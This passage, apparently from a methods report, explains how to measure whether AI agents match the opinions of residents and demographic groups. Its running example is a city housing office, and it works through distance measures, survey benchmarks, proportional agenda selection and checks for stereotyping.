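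The office could use the same idea by giving the same 200 files and instructions to three different models. Where the models disagree most, the instructions probably leave the choice open, and the council could settle those cases itself.

### Recovering the weights behind a decision

Anyone can read the trade-offs in a scoring rule from its points. An agent has no list of points, so the office has to estimate its trade-offs from its choices. It can run the same kind of choice experiment on the agent as on residents, asking which of two invented households should come first. It then fits a logistic regression:

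ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁(child_A − child_B) + b₂(months_A − months_B)

Here p is the probability that the agent chooses household A, "child" is 1 if a household includes a child and 0 if not, and "months" is the number of months the household has waited. The term b₀ accounts for any tendency to choose whichever household comes first.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent's choices give a weight of 0.8 for a child and 0.05 for each month of waiting. A child then counts as much as 0.8/0.05 = 16 months of waiting. If residents' choices between the same pairs give weights of 0.6 and 0.10, a child counts as much as only 6 months for them.

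If a childless couple has waited ten months longer than a couple with a child, the family's advantage for the agent is 0.8 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.3, so the agent chooses the family about 57% of the time. For residents, the advantage is 0.6 − 10 × 0.10 = −0.4, so they choose the family about 40% of the time. The agent and the residents favour different households whenever the childless couple has waited between 6 and 16 months longer.

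The office should compare these ratios, not the weights themselves, because the weights also depend on how erratic the choices are. If tired residents chose more randomly, their weights might fall to 0.3 and 0.05, but a child would still count as 6 months. So the agent's 0.8 being larger than the residents' 0.6 is not evidence that the agent gives children more priority. Ratios become unreliable, however, when the denominator is close to zero. If the plausible range for the agent's monthly weight were 0.02 to 0.08, a child could count as anything from 10 to 40 months, even if the 0.8 were exactly right.

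Inferring values from choices has worked well on some language models. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models, each with and without reasoning, choose between drugs, policies and software products described by four features each. Feature weights fitted to these choices predicted 80% of choices in new pairs. However, the feature a model named as most important had the largest estimated influence only 61% of the time, so asking the models for their reasons would have been a poor substitute.

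Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had less success inferring values from choices in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*. They asked models from the Qwen3.5 family to act as patients, physicians or operations staff and choose between set-ups for an emergency department with different waiting times and opening hours. They found evidence in only two of six combinations of model and role that these features predicted choices better than the order of the options did. In the other four, dividing the weight on one feature by the weight on another would have produced a number with little meaning.

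The office should therefore leave some pairs out of the regression and check that the weights predict those pairs better than order alone does. It should also check that the choices are consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does this before estimating any preferences, for example by testing whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The models' preferences were broadly stable, but irrelevant alternatives affected their choices. For the housing office, adding a third household to the list might change how the system ranks the first two.

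Comparing many pairs of options is also safer than searching for the single point where a model's choice flips, because a trivial change to the prompt can reverse an answer. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tests how much money a model would want before accepting an inconvenience for its user. In one case during the test's development, changing a single space in the prompt turned Gemini 2.0 Flash's "accept" into "reject".

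Residents have to judge the same pairs as the agent, and preferably have a reason to answer honestly. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes telling human recruiters that their answers will affect the recommendations they later receive. The office should also compare more than averages. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), language models matched how often people chose each feature fairly well, but did not consistently reproduce how people combined features. The agent and the residents might both choose the household with a child in 60% of pairs and still disagree about how many months a child should count for.

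A model that agrees with people on simple pairs of cases may not agree with them on real case files. Pokharel and colleagues found that models and ordinary people made broadly similar choices when asked to pick one household from each of ten pairs. But when the models ranked real households, their rankings predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the existing vulnerability scores did.

### Confounding, proxies and rare cases

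Running the regression on past decisions instead of invented pairs can give misleading weights, because features of real households are correlated. Suppose the agent gives a child a weight of 0.5 and an overcrowded flat 1.0, and overcrowding is 30 percentage points more common among families with children. If the regression leaves out overcrowding, it will estimate a child's weight as roughly 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.8. The office would then report that a child counts as 16 months when the true figure is 10. Invented pairs avoid this because, in them, overcrowding is equally common in households with and without children.

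Even an accurate weight does not show why a group gets priority. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) studied PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that ranked indigenous households higher than others. Experimental data showed that these households also gained much more from it. Given those gains, the ranking was consistent with valuing indigenous households 11.7% less than others. If a flat did twice as much good for families as for other households, an agent that ranked the two groups equally would be valuing each unit of benefit to families half as much. The office would need data on how much different households benefit from a flat to tell whether a group ranks high because it is valued more or because it gains more, and few offices have that data.

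A proxy is a feature that stands in for another. If the office deletes information about children from the files but leaves in the distance to the nearest school, the agent may treat a short distance as a sign of a family and give distance the weight it would have given to children. Björkegren and colleagues warn that if an analysis leaves out race, a racially biased policy can look like a preference for a certain income level. One check is to restore the missing feature. If the weight on distance then falls to nearly zero, distance was probably standing in for children.

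Random pairs also include few rare cases. If one household in a hundred includes a wheelchair user, 500 random pairs will contain only about ten with such a household. If the agent happened to choose that household all ten times, the regression could not set an upper limit on the weight the agent gives to wheelchair use. The office can fix this by inventing more pairs with wheelchair users. An unusual response to a rare combination of traits is harder to find. For example, an agent might move people to the bottom of the list when they are fleeing violence and have no proof of income. The office's best chance of finding such a response is to read the files of households that the agent ranked far lower than the estimated weights predict.

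## Computing how closely a system matches a population

Once the housing office has answers to the same questions from its residents and its agent, it can compute how much the two sets of answers differ. Several formulas measure this, and they can rank the same systems differently. A score also means little until the office knows what a perfect match and random guessing would score.

### Four measures of distance

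Suppose the office asks whether households in danger should get flats first, with options from 1, "strongly agree", to 4, "strongly disagree". In this invented example, the shares of residents who pick each option are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The office compares three agents. Agent A gives "strongly agree" too rarely and "agree" too often, with shares of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Agent B also gives "strongly agree" too rarely, but it gives "strongly disagree" too often, with shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Agent C always answers "agree".

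**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P and Q are the two sets of shares, and y is an option. For Agent B, the formula gives ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so a fifth of its answers would have to change to match the residents.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares each set of shares with the average of the two, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/M(y))

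The Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on ratios, so extra answers on a rare option count for more than extra answers on a common one. For Agent B, the two sums are 0.066 and 0.058, and half their total, 0.062, is the divergence. Its square root, 0.25, is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state the base of the logarithm and whether they report the divergence or the distance, since the same mismatch here is 0.06 as a divergence and 0.25 as a distance.

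**Wasserstein distance** also counts how far each answer has to move. On an ordered scale, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals, F, usually divided by the longest possible move:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)| / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. The residents' running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and Agent B's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The gaps between the two sets of totals add up to 0.6, and dividing by 3 gives 0.2.

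**Mean squared distance** compares only averages. The analyst rescales the answers to run from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the two averages for each question, and takes the mean of the squares over all questions. The residents average 2.0 and Agent B averages 2.6. That gap is a fifth of the scale, or 0.2 after rescaling, so its square is 0.04.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
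| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Wasserstein | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Squared distance | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0 |

Total variation is the same for Agent A and Agent B. The Jensen–Shannon distance is larger for B only because few residents chose option 4, not because that option is at the far end. The Wasserstein distance is three times as large for B as for A. Agent C is perfect by squared distance, although 70% of residents gave an answer that it never gives.

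Total variation and Jensen–Shannon suit unordered options, such as a choice between danger, waiting time and a lottery. Wasserstein suits ordered scales. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) uses it because, when everyone answers "a great deal", it scores a model that always answers "a fair amount" as closer than one that always answers "not at all". Squared distance is enough when only the average matters.

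Shifting answers by one option produces a smaller normalised Wasserstein distance on longer scales. Moving 30% of answers to the next option gives a distance of 0.3 on a yes-or-no question, 0.1 on a four-point scale and 0.03 on a ten-point scale. An average over questions with different scales therefore depends partly on how many options each question has.

### How a small distance can hide a lost view

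Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people's answers have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a system's have shares of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation distance is ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which looks like a close match. But, like the agent that eliminated the lottery, the system never gives an answer that some people want. Here that is one person in ten, or 400 households on a waiting list of 4,000. A system with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same distance but gives all three answers.

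The Kullback–Leibler divergence of people's answers (P) from the system's (Q), Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), is an older measure that becomes infinite if the system never gives an answer that somebody chose. This makes it useful for detecting a lost view but poor as a score, because a single infinite value makes an average over 40 questions infinite.

A simpler check is to list every answer that at least 5% of people chose, alongside how often the system gives it. This requires enough runs to pick up the less common answers. A system that gives an answer 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of never giving it in 30 runs, but almost no chance of never giving it in 100. The human shares need checking too, because 10% of 48 respondents is only about five people.

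### What to compare a score with

Even a perfectly matched system would not score exactly zero, because the office sees only a sample of its answers. If the true shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the total variation distance between those shares and the system's answers will average about 0.05 with 100 runs and about 0.015 with 1,000. Libovický found that mean squared distance needed about 100 runs to settle and Kullback–Leibler divergence needed several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

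The survey also adds noise. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, estimated this noise by bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 new random samples from the existing answers for each demographic group. The 95% interval for the normalised Wasserstein distance was about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 wide for groups of more than 300. For the smallest groups, a difference of 0.1 between two systems would be too small to distinguish from noise.

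As a second comparison, the office scores a system that knows nothing about residents and picks each option a quarter of the time. On the question about households in danger, this system has a total variation distance of 0.20, a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.20, a Wasserstein distance of 0.17 and a squared distance of 0.028. It ties with Agent B on the first measure and beats it on the other three. Without this comparison, the office might have called Agent B's total variation distance of 0.20 a decent match.

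Distances between real populations help in judging whether a system's distance is large or small. In Libovický's figures from the World Values Survey, the mean squared distance is 0.009 between the United States and Britain, 0.022 between Britain and Czechia, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The housing office could compare renters with owners, and split its survey in half at random to see how much two samples of the same population differ. Suppose the two halves are 0.03 apart by total variation, renters and owners are 0.15 apart, and the guesser is 0.25 from residents as a whole. An agent at 0.12 is clearly better than guessing, but its error is nearly as large as the disagreement between renters and owners.

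### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two data sets from 2023 established this kind of comparison. One is OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, had asked the US public. They took the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each answer option and compared them with the answers of the whole public and of 60 groups within it. Their score is one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of answers, so 1 is a perfect match.

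Each of the 60 groups was closer to the whole public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Some models trained further on human feedback did worse than models without such training. One of them, text-davinci-003, usually assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single option. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, turning the majority view among Democrats into a nearly unanimous one. Telling models to answer as members of a group helped a little, but they still matched some groups better than others.

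The highest scores in the study are harder to interpret. OpenAI's ada, a small model without feedback training, came closer to every income group and every ideological group than the other eight models did. It scored 0.822 with moderates, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. Ada was one of the weakest models, so it seems unlikely that it scored highest because it modeled Americans' opinions best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such models give near-even answers, so ada may have scored well as a random guesser can, by spreading its answers almost evenly across the options.

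*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. It tested one Anthropic model and scored the model's similarity to each country as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between their answer distributions. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to "a strong economy". That answer was chosen by 41% of respondents in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia.

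Asking the questions in Russian did not bring the model closer to Russians. Asking how someone from Russia would answer did so overall, but on some questions the model overshot. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring such changes with

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

where D is any distance, P₀ is the model's default answers, P_s its answers with the instruction and P_H people's answers. A positive Δ means the instruction helped. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. For this one answer, the gap grew from 30 points to 43, so Δ is −13 points. The instruction moved the model in the right direction but left it further from Russians than before.

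### Comparing countries since 2023

Later studies cover more countries and models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested seven models with questions from the World Values Survey. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele's summary, the models matched opinion best in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and worst in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Asking the questions in a country's own language improved the match slightly.

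One might expect a model to match the country that built it. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested this with Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, using Slovakia in place of Poland because the survey round had no Polish data. They told each model to answer as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. The single question was "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the average normalised Wasserstein distances:

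| | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its home country, and the Chinese model was furthest from China. Czolgowski and Iyasele think Gemma and Bielik matched China well because 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1. Models tend to repeat one answer, so they match concentrated answers more easily than the wide spread of American answers.

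The paper's description of Gemma as answering 7 for nearly everyone does not fit its figures, though. The normalised distance is always at least the gap between the two averages divided by 9. Since the Chinese average is 2.8, a model that always answered 7 would be about 0.47 from China, but the reported distance is 0.199. Gemma must have given much lower answers for Chinese people. The study is good evidence against assuming that models favour their home country, but it used only one question and three fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about any particular country.

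*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. On OpinionQA's Wasserstein score, GPT-4o-mini reached 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 94.6% and 89.9%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the models consistently represent religious opinion less well.

The other figures make this less certain. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was almost the same on religious questions for GPT-4o-mini and slightly better for Gemini. If the religious questions had fewer answer options, their Wasserstein scores would be lower even with equally good answers. GPT-4o-mini also scored lower on demographic topics (88.8%) than on religion.

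The two measures seem to disagree much more for smaller models. For Llama-3.2-1B in Taiwan, the Wasserstein score is 0.95, which on a four-point scale means that at most 15% of answers are on the wrong option. The Jensen–Shannon figure is 0.88, which means that the model's answers and the population's barely overlap. These figures can hardly describe the same questions. The first probably covers non-religious questions and the second religious ones.

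Prompting in the local language improved the match in all three cases that Shankar and colleagues tabulate. With Sinhala prompts, the Jensen–Shannon figure for Gemma-3 in Sri Lanka fell from 0.47 to 0.32. But the Hellinger distance, another measure that ignores the order of options, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

A system can score well on each country and still misrepresent the differences between countries. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 40% in another support a policy. A system that gives 65% and 55% is 15 points off in each country, and so is one that gives 95% and 25%. The first shrinks the real gap of 40 points to 10, and the second stretches it to 70. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) call these errors flattening and caricature, and propose a measure that detects them. They tested four models with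 three prompting methods on two survey topics. The prompting method that most often scored best on the usual distance measures also flattened the differences between countries the most, for every model and topic.

The result also depends on how the tester obtains the model's distribution. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with 13 countries on 101 questions. It uses 21,008 responses, one for each combination of question, country, model and prompt. A single response can show a country's whole range of views only if the model states percentages. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe earlier research in which models were better at stating percentages than at producing individual answers in the right proportions. An agent might therefore tell the council correctly that 60% of residents favour a rule, but fail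 to reproduce that split when it answers as 1,000 residents one at a time.

### Whether the right answers go together

All of these measures treat each question separately, so they miss the population's correlation structure, meaning which answers tend to go together. Suppose half of residents want danger to come first and half want local ties to count, but only 10% want both (invented figures), which gives a correlation of −0.6. A system that simulates residents could say yes to each question half the time, independently. Its distance would be zero on both questions, but 25% of its simulated residents would want both. If the council were considering a rule that combined the two, the simulation would make the rule look two and a half times as popular as it is.

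Libovický measured this with 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four small models. For every pair of questions, Libovický computed the correlation between answers, both across people in a country and across repeated runs of a model, treating each run as one respondent. The structural distance between the two resulting tables of correlations is based on the squared differences between their entries. This distance has no obvious maximum, so a comparison with human populations is needed to interpret it.

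A Mistral model that reasoned before answering and sampled its answers had the lowest mean squared distance from American answers, 0.022, the same as the distance between Britain and Czechia. But its structural distance from Americans was 1.62, while the structural distances between the six human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers were too strongly correlated, as if everyone followed a simple ideology. In the same set-up, Llama 3 had a larger mean squared distance (0.059) but a smaller structural distance (1.29). Across all set-ups, models with closer averages tended to have slightly worse structure.

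When the same Mistral model always generated the most likely continuation instead of sampling, its mean squared distance rose from 0.022 to 0.188, almost three times that between Germany and Iran.

Part of the excessive correlation may come from how the test was run. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so it could see its earlier answers, and it had no instruction to answer as a different person in each run. Giving each run its own persona might produce a more realistic pattern of correlations.

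In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making the small model phi-3 answer like each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. One was a persona prompt that told the model to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, which has a separate version for each group, fine-tuned (trained further) on posts from a matching Reddit forum. Each version answered 193 questions 500 times. The researchers measured the distance from survey answers using Wasserstein distance for questions with ordered answers and total variation for the rest.

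The researchers calculated correlations across the ten groups' average answers, which show whether groups that favour one thing also tend to favour another. For comparison, they computed a floor by shuffling the survey averages among the groups and a ceiling by comparing two random halves of the survey respondents.

| | Distance from survey answers | Match with correlations between questions | Match with correlations between topics |
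|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.198 | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Shuffled survey data | – | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the survey | – | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Fine-tuning came closer on individual questions, while persona prompts reproduced more of the pattern between questions. The fine-tuned versions' answers to a question often varied more than the answers of real people in a group, while the persona prompts produced too little variety. The liberal persona gave the same answer every time to 17 of the questions.

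There are only ten groups, and they overlap (a German woman belongs to two of them), so the small difference between the methods is weak evidence about which is better in general. The finding that neither came close to the ceiling is much clearer. A larger model might do better, but a good match on individual questions would not be enough to show that it does.

The housing office needs this test only if it uses the agent to simulate residents, for example to predict support for a package of rules. To run the test, the office has to keep each resident's answers linked across questions, because the percentages for each question do not show which answers came from the same resident.

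### Coverage and validity of written answers

Distances need a fixed list of options, which a written briefing does not have. For open-ended answers, the office can use coverage and validity, which Wu and Bodhwani write as

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

where H is the set of views that people support or consider defensible, M is the set that the system lists, and M ∩ H is the set of views on both lists. The bars mean "the number of".

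Suppose the council asks the agent what residents think about letting caseworkers overrule its ranking. A panel of residents has already confirmed six views. The agent lists eight points, but two are the same point in different words, which leaves seven. Four of the seven match the residents' views, so coverage is 4/6 = 0.67 and validity is 4/7 = 0.57. If the repeated point was one of the matches and the evaluator counted it twice, validity would wrongly rise to 5/8 = 0.63.

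The hardest step is deciding whether two views match. The agent might write that caseworkers make mistakes, while residents say that caseworkers have favourites. An evaluator who counts this as a match would raise coverage from 0.67 to 0.83. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, especially on views that may be unfamiliar to the judge.

The scores also depend on who supplied the residents' list, because omitting a view that nobody put to the panel does not lower the agent's score. The office could reduce this problem by first asking residents an open question and then having the panel confirm the views they give. It should also publish the views the agent missed alongside the scores. If one of them is that caseworkers favour applicants who speak their own language, the council can investigate that claim, which a coverage of 0.67 alone would not reveal.

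## Checking that groups are represented fairly

"Fair representation" has at least four senses, and a system can succeed in one and fail in another. For example, an agent can be accurate about the city's residents as a whole but badly wrong about some of them. It can also report every group's opinions correctly but leave one group's concerns off the council's agenda.

Equal accuracy means that the system describes one group about as accurately as another. Proportional voice means that when there is room for only a few views, every large enough group with a shared view gets some of that room. Fair portrayal means that the system describes a group without stereotyping it or erasing the differences among its members. Balanced approval means that people on opposing sides of an issue approve of the system's answer about equally.

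### Equal accuracy

A perfect overall score can hide large errors, as an example from Wu and Bodhwani shows. To adapt it to the housing office, suppose half of the residents have children. When asked whether families should get flats first, 80% of residents with children say yes, but only 20% of the others do. The agent predicts the reverse, with 20% for residents with children and 80% for the rest. Its prediction for all residents together is still correct, at 50%.

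If groups do not overlap, the overall share is the sum of each group's share multiplied by its size, w:

P(yes) = Σ w_g × P(yes | g)

For the residents this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and for the agent it gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The total variation distance between the two is 0, so the agent appears to match the residents perfectly. Within each group, however, the distance is 0.6, so the agent would have to change 60% of its answers to match the residents' answers. Few real systems will swap the two groups' rates exactly, but smaller errors in opposite directions also cancel.

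The office therefore has to compute a distance for each group before it combines them. There are three common ways to do this. A pooled score counts every household equally, a group-averaged score counts every group equally, and a worst-group score is simply the largest distance. Suppose the office tests two agents on its waiting list of 4,000 households (all figures are invented):

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
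|---|---|---|
| Distance for 3,000 households in rented flats | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distance for 600 households in shelters | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Distance for 400 households sleeping outdoors | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Pooled score | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Group-averaged score | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Worst-group score | 0.45 | 0.12 |

Agent 1 has the better pooled score, although almost half of its answers for people sleeping outdoors are wrong. Agent 2 is much better on the other two scores. The office could reasonably choose Agent 1 to predict how the people on the list would vote as a whole, but it should choose Agent 2 to find out what each kind of household needs.

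The group-averaged score depends on how the office divides people into groups. If it split the renters into those under and over 40, and Agent 1 had a distance of 0.05 for both, the average would fall from 0.22 to 0.18 with no change in any answer. The worst-group score is harder to improve by regrouping people, and in this example it would stay at 0.45.

The weakness of the worst-group score is that it reflects sampling error as well as poor performance. Suppose an agent is exactly right about 20 groups, but the survey reached only 48 people in each. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, sampling error alone would make the largest of the 20 distances about 0.15 on average. Dropping the small groups would make the score steadier, but it could remove the people the office is most likely to get wrong, so interviewing more of them is better.

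The office should run two further checks, which take little extra work. It should test combinations of traits wherever it has enough respondents, because an agent can be accurate about women and about older people but wrong about older women. It should also include questions on which groups agree, because an agent may predict differences that don't exist. For example, it might predict that 80% of renters and 40% of people in shelters want the office to answer letters faster, when the true figure is 60% for both groups.

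### A proportional share of voice

Accuracy is the right standard for an agent that estimates opinions, but an agent that chooses items for an agenda has to leave most of them out. Choosing the most popular items can leave a large minority unrepresented.

Suppose 100 residents are choosing five items for a council meeting's agenda. Sixty approve of items a, b, c, d and e, 20 approve only of f, and 20 approve only of g. Items a to e have 60 votes each, so they fill the agenda, and the other 40 residents get none of the items they approved of.

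Justified representation forbids this. Aziz and colleagues introduced the rule in 2017 for elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. With n people and k places, whenever at least n/k people all approve of the same option, at least one of them must approve of something that was selected. Here n/k is 100/5 = 20, so the supporters of f and the supporters of g are both large enough groups, and the agenda fails both. An agenda of a, b, c, f and g passes, and it also gives the three groups places in proportion to their size.

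The rule is only a minimum, though. An agenda of a, f, g and two items that nobody wants would also pass. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) similarly notes that when choosing seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy the rule, and the other five can be anything. The rule also requires only one satisfied member per group. If one of f's 20 supporters also approved of a, the original agenda would no longer break the rule for that group, even though the other 19 would still have no item they approve of.

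A stricter version, balanced justified representation, requires each selected opinion to represent about the same number of people. The agenda of a, b, c, f and g meets this standard, with 20 people for each item. But a, b and c might be three wordings of the same request, so someone still has to check the list for duplicates.

Neither version protects small groups. With five places on the agenda, a group needs a fifth of the residents to be guaranteed representation. If people sleeping outdoors are a tenth of those taking part, they have that guarantee only if the agenda has at least ten places and they agree on at least one item.

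*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) used the rule to audit real deliberations. It covers 12 sessions run by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, eight on American political reform and four on AI chatbots and agents. Participants talked in groups of about ten and proposed questions for a panel of experts. Moderators then chose which questions the experts would answer.

Nobody had voted on the questions, so the researchers had to estimate who would have approved of which. They used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and treated similar questions as serving the same people. A group counts as dissatisfied if there is a rejected question that suits every member better than any chosen question suits any of them. If the largest dissatisfied group has c members, the score is

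α = c / (n/k)

and the selection fails when α reaches 1. In the first session, participants proposed 57 questions and the moderator chose 8, so a group needed 57/8 ≈ 7.1 members to deserve a place. The largest dissatisfied group had 6, which gives an α of 0.84, a pass.

The moderators' selections failed the check in 6 of the 12 sessions. In the worst one, α was 2.23, meaning that one dissatisfied group had about 60 of the 293 proposed questions, when 27 would have been enough to deserve a place. In three sessions, the moderator did worse than the average random selection. These failures are a good reason to run the check before a session starts, though they don't prove bias, because moderators have other aims, such as asking clear questions that the experts can answer.

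When a computer searched for the best selection from the participants' own questions, its choice always passed, with scores between 0.24 and 0.53. GPT-4o, which wrote new questions to summarise the old ones, had average scores between 0.55 and 1.05. De and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o consistently outperformed the moderators, but their figures include two exceptions. In the only clear one, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 and the moderator's selection scored 0.83. When the researchers generated 100 sets of questions with GPT-4o and kept the best, that set always passed.

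The main uncertainty is whether similar wording means similar interests. The software would probably rate "How do we prevent fraud with postal votes?" and "How do we prevent false claims of fraud with postal votes?" as similar, but the people who asked them may want opposite things. The audit also counts each proposed question as one participant. The housing office can avoid both problems by letting residents tick every item they approve of. For each rejected item, it then counts the supporters who approve of nothing on the agenda. If the count reaches n/k for any item, the agenda fails.

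### Stereotypes and erasure

An agent's summary can caricature a group even when the group's item is on the agenda. According to *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), language models are prone to two such errors. Misportrayal is describing a group as outsiders imagine it, and flattening is making its members sound alike.

Wang and colleagues trace both errors to training. Online text rarely says who wrote it, and a text that mentions blind people, for example, may well have a sighted author. A model that learns from such text picks up other people's views of blind people along with blind people's own views. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which favours the most typical answer over less common ones.

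To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, such as what life was like for them or what they thought of immigration. Others answered while imitating a member of a group they did not belong to. Four models then answered each question 100 times "from the perspective of" each group, and the researchers measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of actual group members or to the imitations.

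For the question about what life was like, the researchers made 24 comparisons for each identity, using six measures and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

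Flattening was more widespread, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant explained that he used both "he" and "they".

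Giving the model a name common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre, was a partial remedy. It often brought the model's answers closer to those of Black men than the label "Black man" did. Raising the temperature to make the answers more random worked badly, because GPT-4 started to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

These models date from 2023, but Wang and colleagues expected the problem to persist in later models, and some later evidence supports this. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers from GPT-4o mini stayed too similar even when the prompt described how a particular individual had behaved.

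*When Synthetic Users Fail* argues that models exaggerate the differences between groups rather than flattening the groups. In its tests, traits such as country determined simulated people's answers much more than real people's. But a model can do both. Suppose 70% of applicants over 60 and 40% of younger applicants want waiting time to come first. An agent that answers yes for every older applicant and no for every younger one erases the disagreement within each group and widens the gap between the groups from 30 percentage points to 100.

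An evaluator therefore has to measure the variety within groups separately from the differences between them. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* measures the differences. It calculates how far each simulated country's answers are from the average across all the countries, then divides that by the same figure for real people. A score of 100% means that the simulated differences are as large as the real ones. When a prompt gave only a person's country, scores ranged from 184% to 501%, so the models exaggerated the differences. When it gave a detailed profile built from a fixed list of traits, scores fell to between 14% and 59%. Part of that drop may come from the profiles, because the researchers drew the same kinds of traits for every country.

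The measure checks only the size of the differences, not their direction. The agent that confused residents with and without children would score 100%, because the gap between its two groups is as large as the real one. An office should therefore use it alongside the distance for each group.

The result of a fairness check also depends on which traits the evaluator checks. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models, mostly small ones that anyone can download, and found that their free text reflected a persona's gender and country but not its age or social class. A housing office that checked only for gender would miss the loss of class, which is probably more relevant to housing.

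The people described in a written summary are the best judges of it. Suppose the agent summarises 200 comments from people who sleep outdoors. The office can show the summary to a dozen of these people and ask what is wrong or missing. It can also compare the summary with a list of views that staff compiled from the comments by hand. The office should be careful about leaving this comparison to another model. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to overestimate how many distinct opinions a text contains. A model used as a judge might count one view worded three ways as three views, and so conclude that the summary covers more views than it does.

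### Balanced approval

The office can ask people on each side what they think of the agent's answers, rather than compare the answers with data about people. Two large American studies have done this. The first asked people whether an answer represented their view, and the second asked whether they approved of it.

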